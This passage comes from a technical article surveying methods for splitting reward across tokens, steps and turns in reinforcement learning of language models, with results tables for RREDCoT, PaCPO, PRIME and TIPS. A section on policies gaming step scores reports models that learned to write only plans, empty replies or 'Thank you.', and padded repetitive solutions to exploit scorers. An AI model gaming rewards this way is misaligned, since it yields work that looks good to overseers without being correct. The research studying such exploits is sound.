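RED raised the reward model's score in all six cases, but GPT-4's evaluations showed a clear improvement in only three. Both policies trained on the reward model's score, so a higher score shows faster optimisation, not necessarily better answers. A third task used separate reward models for helpfulness and harm. On that task, adding RED to RLOO, a simpler training algorithm than PPO, raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but also the harm score from 0.85 to 2.05.

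Accurate credit may not be the main source of the gains. Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards, with the noise as large as the rewards' usual spread within an answer, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. Training still went better than when the whole score was given at the end. They warn that the method can't accurately reward steps of reasoning, so they don't expect it to help much with mathematics or code.

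### Step rewards from the ratio of two models

Another method builds the split into the reward model itself. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) uses two language models, one that it trains and a fixed reference, and defines the reward for a token as

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where π_φ is the trained model, π_ref is the reference and β is now a scale factor. With β = 1, a token to which the trained model gives a probability of 0.6 and the reference 0.3 earns 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, it earns −1.10.

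The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so their logarithms add, and the token rewards sum to the log-ratio for the whole answer. Training adjusts π_φ so that this sum predicts the label, for instance by treating the logistic function of the sum as the probability that the answer is correct. This is return decomposition with a different loss and a special form of reward. The form also removes the shared constant, because adding the same amount to every token's reward would stop the probabilities from summing to 1.

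Researchers call these implicit process rewards, because nobody labels the individual steps. The experiments used 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Adding step labels did not improve the results further, which may mean that the outcome labels were enough or that this kind of model makes poor use of step labels.

PRIME, the method of Cui (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, uses these rewards to train a policy. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, each round works as follows:

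1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy, and check whether each is correct.
2. Update π_φ on these outcomes.
3. Combine the token rewards with the reward for the outcome, and subtract a baseline taken from the other answers to the same prompt.
4. Update the policy and repeat.

The second step keeps the reward model up to date with the policy's own answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way improved by an average of 15.1% over its starting point on several reasoning benchmarks. The starting point had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so that figure does not show how much the token rewards contributed.

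*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) assigns a log-ratio to each of an agent's actions and trains on comparisons between episodes instead of outcomes. For two episodes of the same task, the probability of preferring one is the logistic function of its summed log-ratios minus the other's. A single model therefore learns from the comparisons and divides the credit among the actions.

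### One signal for every token

All of these methods have a simple rival. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives every token of an answer the same advantage:

$$A^{(k)} = \frac{R^{(k)} - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each token of a correct answer gets +1.73 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.58. In the example about prime numbers, tokens in the false sentence would get the same value as tokens in the true ones. As with equal sharing, repetition over many answers tends to correct such errors, because false sentences appear more often in low-scoring answers.

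Splitting the score is worthwhile only if it beats training on outcomes alone with the same resources, and the evidence that it does is weak. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) lists average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for PRIME's model and several models that other groups trained on outcomes alone, all starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. PRIME's model scored 48.9%, and two of the outcome-only models scored 48.0% and 48.3%. The comparison is rough because the training data and settings differed, but a large benefit from splitting seems unlikely.

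RREDCoT is a more direct test. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, adapt RUDDER to long reasoning traces, where running an evaluation after each of 25,000 tokens would be impractical. Their method has three stages:

1. Split the trace at line breaks, then repeatedly merge the neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy until the desired number remains. Entropy is high where the model could have continued in many different ways, so the remaining cuts tend to fall at real choices.
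2. After each segment, measure how probable the model itself finds the reference answer y* and a reference solution u*.
3. Credit each segment with the change in these probabilities, and scale the credits into shares of the answer's total.

Before scaling, the credit for the segment that takes the trace from t to t + 1 segments is

$$\sigma_t \propto \big[p_{t+1}(y^*) - p_t(y^*)\big] + \big[p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*)\big]$$

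where p_t is the model's probability after the first t segments. The first bracket measures whether the model could now give the right answer immediately. The second estimates whether further reasoning is more likely to lead there. If a segment raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.7, the first bracket is 0.5.

The second bracket depends on the reference solution being typical of good solutions. If a problem has several very different good solutions, a trace that takes a different approach from the reference can get too little credit. An alternative is to finish the trace many times from each cut and count the successes, but that took 100 hours of GPU time for 30 questions.

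The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after 500 training steps on a 4-billion-parameter model.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.2 | 42.9 | 26.7 | 90.6 | 78.1 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 91.5 | 80.4 |
| RREDCoT | 90.8 | 58.3 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 82.3 |

RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four benchmarks and slightly worse on one. Its largest lead, 5.8 points, amounts to less than two questions, because each AIME competition has only 30. RREDCoT also had access to the reference solutions and used 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power. With that much, GRPO could have trained for 750 to 1,000 steps.

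Ielanskyi and colleagues also examined methods that estimate which tokens influenced the text without using the correct answer. One such method removes a piece of the trace and measures the effect. Its results closely matched the size of each token's gradient, which ordinary training already takes into account, so using them as extra weights would add little. The researchers suspect the same is true of attention weights. By contrast, RREDCoT's credits agreed fairly well with the results of finishing the traces many times, especially late in a trace.

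### Turns in conversations and agent runs

When a model talks to a user or operates tools, a turn is the natural unit of credit. Unlike with a single written answer, the record of these turns may omit something that affected the outcome. Zhang proves that such an omission can make it impossible to determine even the sign of a step's credit. Suppose an agent chooses between two tools based on something missing from the log, and every run succeeds. The first tool may work everywhere while the second would fail half the time, or the reverse, and the log would be the same either way. The reliable remedy is to restore the exact situation, try another action and compare the results. Feeding the old text back into the model does not restore the state of a website or a database.

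*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu et al., 2026) uses this kind of branching. The method runs the agent for a few actions, groups the runs that end in the same situation, and continues several times from each situation. It credits the early actions with the success rate from the situation they led to, minus the average success rate. It credits each continuation according to how its result compares with the others from the same situation. For example, if equally many runs reach two situations, and three of four continuations succeed from the first but only one of four from the second, the actions leading to the first get +0.25 and those leading to the second get −0.25.

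With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method completed 90.1% of household tasks in the simulated environment ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. In a simulated online shop, the figures were 80.2% and 56.8%. However, the GRPO results come from earlier papers. The new method also learned from successful example runs, starting near the goal and gradually moving the starting point back, so the improvement is not due to credit assignment alone.

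Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more closely controlled test on conversations in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* In one of their 180 scenarios, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a presentation. He should review her slides if she can attend, or present in her place if she can't, but at first only she knows whether she can. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one such private fact, and no plan is right in both. At the end, a program checks whether both speakers recorded the same workable plan, and a language model checks whether the conversation supports it.

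Their method, PaCPO, asks the agent after every turn which plan it would record if the conversation stopped there. This question stays outside the conversation. The method turns the answer into a potential and applies potential-based shaping:

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}, \qquad \Phi_t = 0.25\,M_t + 0.10\,d_t$$

M_t is 1 if the current plan fits its own version of the scenario. Once the private fact is known in both versions, d_t is 1 if the plan fits and the plan from the other version would not fit. Suppose Leo first intends to take over, and Maya then says she can attend. His plan changes to reviewing the slides, and the potential rises from 0 to 0.35. That turn's reward is 0.35, and the last turn's reward is the final score minus 0.35, so the total stays the same.

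All the training methods used 384 practice conversations. The table shows how many of 240 test tasks the agent completed.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No training | 49 |
| PPO, score at the end | 60 |
| GRPO | 63 |
| GiGPO | 59 |
| GraphGPO | 58 |
| PaCPO with its credits moved to random turns | 63 |
| PaCPO | 68 |

GiGPO and GraphGPO assign credit to single steps by comparing runs that pass through the same state. They did no better than GRPO here, probably because free conversations rarely reach the same state twice. PaCPO leads both GRPO and the version with shuffled credits by five tasks. Chance could produce a lead of that size, so the evidence that the timing of the credits matters is weak. PaCPO also needed extra computation, since the model had to state a plan after every turn.

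Kang and colleagues mention two other methods, SOTOPIA-RL and SAVOIR, which divide a language model's rating of a whole conversation among its turns. The quality of the rating limits such methods. Across thirteen models, 36% of the conversations that a language model rated at least 8 out of 10 for reaching their goal failed at least one of the two checks at the end, because the recorded plan did not work or the conversation did not support it. Dividing such a high rating among the turns would reward them despite the failure.

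### When the policy games the step scores

Step scores give a policy more opportunities to exploit scoring mistakes than a single final score does. Cheng and colleagues trained a step scorer on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked whether each step of a mathematical solution was correct, and then used its scores to train language models. When each step's credit was the sum of the scores from that step on, as is standard in reinforcement learning, training collapsed after about 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on the benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

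One of their training examples shows the cause. A model wrote three steps of general planning and six steps of solution, several of which were wrong. The scorer correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores. But with summed scores, the planning steps got credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and all six solution steps got negative credits, so the model learned to write plans but no solutions. Longer planning makes this worse, because each extra harmless step adds to the total.

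A chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step, so Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum:

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{up to and including the worst step} \\ 0 & \text{after it} \end{cases}$$

In practice, they use a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight, with the largest weights on the lowest scores, and then adds up the results as usual. With this version, all nine steps in the example got negative credit, and the first wrong step got the most. Extra planning no longer helps, because another good step cannot raise the minimum.

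With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The table shows average accuracy on the same five benchmarks. The last column shows the results when training also used known answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems.

| Base model | Before training | Outcomes only | Step scores only | Step scores and some outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
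| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training on step scores alone reached about the same final accuracy as training on outcomes alone. Models trained with step scores got there in about 30% of the updates, though that figure doesn't count collecting the human labels or training the scorer. Combining step scores with outcomes did best for all three base models, but for Qwen2.5-Math-7B nearly all of the advantage comes from one benchmark with 40 questions. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0% and outcomes alone averaged 45.3%.

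Using the minimum only delayed the gaming. At update 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to write replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. These replies score highly because they contain no incorrect step, and the scorer, which processes text from left to right, cannot take into account that no solution will follow. Taking the minimum reverses the sum's bias towards more steps, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Including the known answers largely prevented this, since an empty reply never matches the right answer.

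Checking outcomes has weaknesses too. In a run that combined checked outcomes with step scores but doubled the weight of the step scores, the model started writing long, repetitive solutions. These still ended in the right answer, so the checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Inferred step scores and human step scores

The scorer that these models gamed had learned from human judgements of each step. Most methods in this section instead infer step scores from a final score. A person can mark a step as wrong even if the final answer is right, but an inferred score measures how much the step contributes to the final result, so two errors that cancel out can both earn credit. Redistribution is safe because it leaves the total score unchanged, but this also means it cannot correct a bad total. If a reward model prefers flattering answers, for example, RED gives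 a positive reward to the flattering words.

FreePRM, described in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), creates its step labels from the correctness of the final answer. Another common approach finishes a solution many times from each step and labels the step by whether any attempt succeeds. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model can recover from a mistake, so a successful ending does not prove that the step was correct.

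Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, give a theoretical reason to prefer checking the steps themselves. If a shortcut predicts the right answer on the training problems and is easier to learn than real reasoning, outcome-only training favours the shortcut, even with more problems of the same kind. Checking each step rules out the shortcut if the shortcut can't produce valid steps, but a model that guesses the answer and then writes a plausible derivation might violate this condition. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also note that a step scorer trained on outcomes can learn a shortcut too. The check then helps only if the scorer and the policy fail in different ways, which seems less likely when both learn from the same outcomes.

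A similar problem can affect evaluation. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn in *The Horizon Gap* that the step scores used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. A policy that exploits such an assumption would score well in both training and evaluation.

Fan and colleagues measured how well various models find mistakes. Their main test, ProcessBench, contains solutions to mathematics problems, and a model must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

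| Model | What it learned from | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit process rewards, 4B | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| Step scorer, 7B | Human step labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Step scorer, 4B | Repeated attempts to finish from each step | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a judge | No extra training | 63.8 |
| The same judge after TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking as a judge | No extra training | 60.3 |
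| The same judge after TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |

Implicit rewards did worst, although they came from the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, that scored 63.8 as an untrained judge. An untrained judge writes out its reasoning before it decides, whereas the implicit method only uses the model's probabilities. The scorer that used human labels had an older base model, so its lower score does not mean human labels are worse.

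### Step judgements from outcome-only training

The two strongest models in the table also learned only from outcomes, using TIPS, a method Fan and colleagues published in September 2026. TIPS trains a judge rather than the model that solves the problems. The judge reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO gives the same advantage to everything the judge wrote, so nothing checks the step labels directly. The labels improve because a judge that finds the real mistakes predicts the outcome more reliably.

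A lower bound from information theory describes when this should happen:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information that the judge's reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model had already extracted from the solution before reasoning, R. The right side is the uncertainty about the outcome D before reasoning, minus the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate P_e and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if every step label were known. Suppose the outcome starts as a toss-up, or 1 bit of uncertainty. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and the step labels leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If the step labels leave 0.6 bits instead, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information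 about the steps.

The step judgements therefore depend on four conditions, and the experiments show what happens when some of them fail:

- The judge has to reason in writing. When it gave only the labels, its ProcessBench score rose by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with written reasoning.
- The outcome must depend closely on whether the steps are valid. This holds for mathematics but less so for agents, which can also fail because they never took a necessary action. On a test with agent runs, the average gain was only 2.5 to 5.4 points, and one model got worse on one of the four sets of tasks.
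- The judge must not be able to guess the outcome without checking the steps.
- The base model must already be fairly good at checking work step by step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its step judgements improved only briefly and then got worse. The researchers think it had found a shortcut.

Better step judgements also had little effect on choosing between answers. When the stronger judge picked the best of eight solutions, its choice was correct 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after. The most common answer was correct 67.8% of the time. The experiments did not use the judge's step labels to train a policy, where mistakes in the labels would matter far more.
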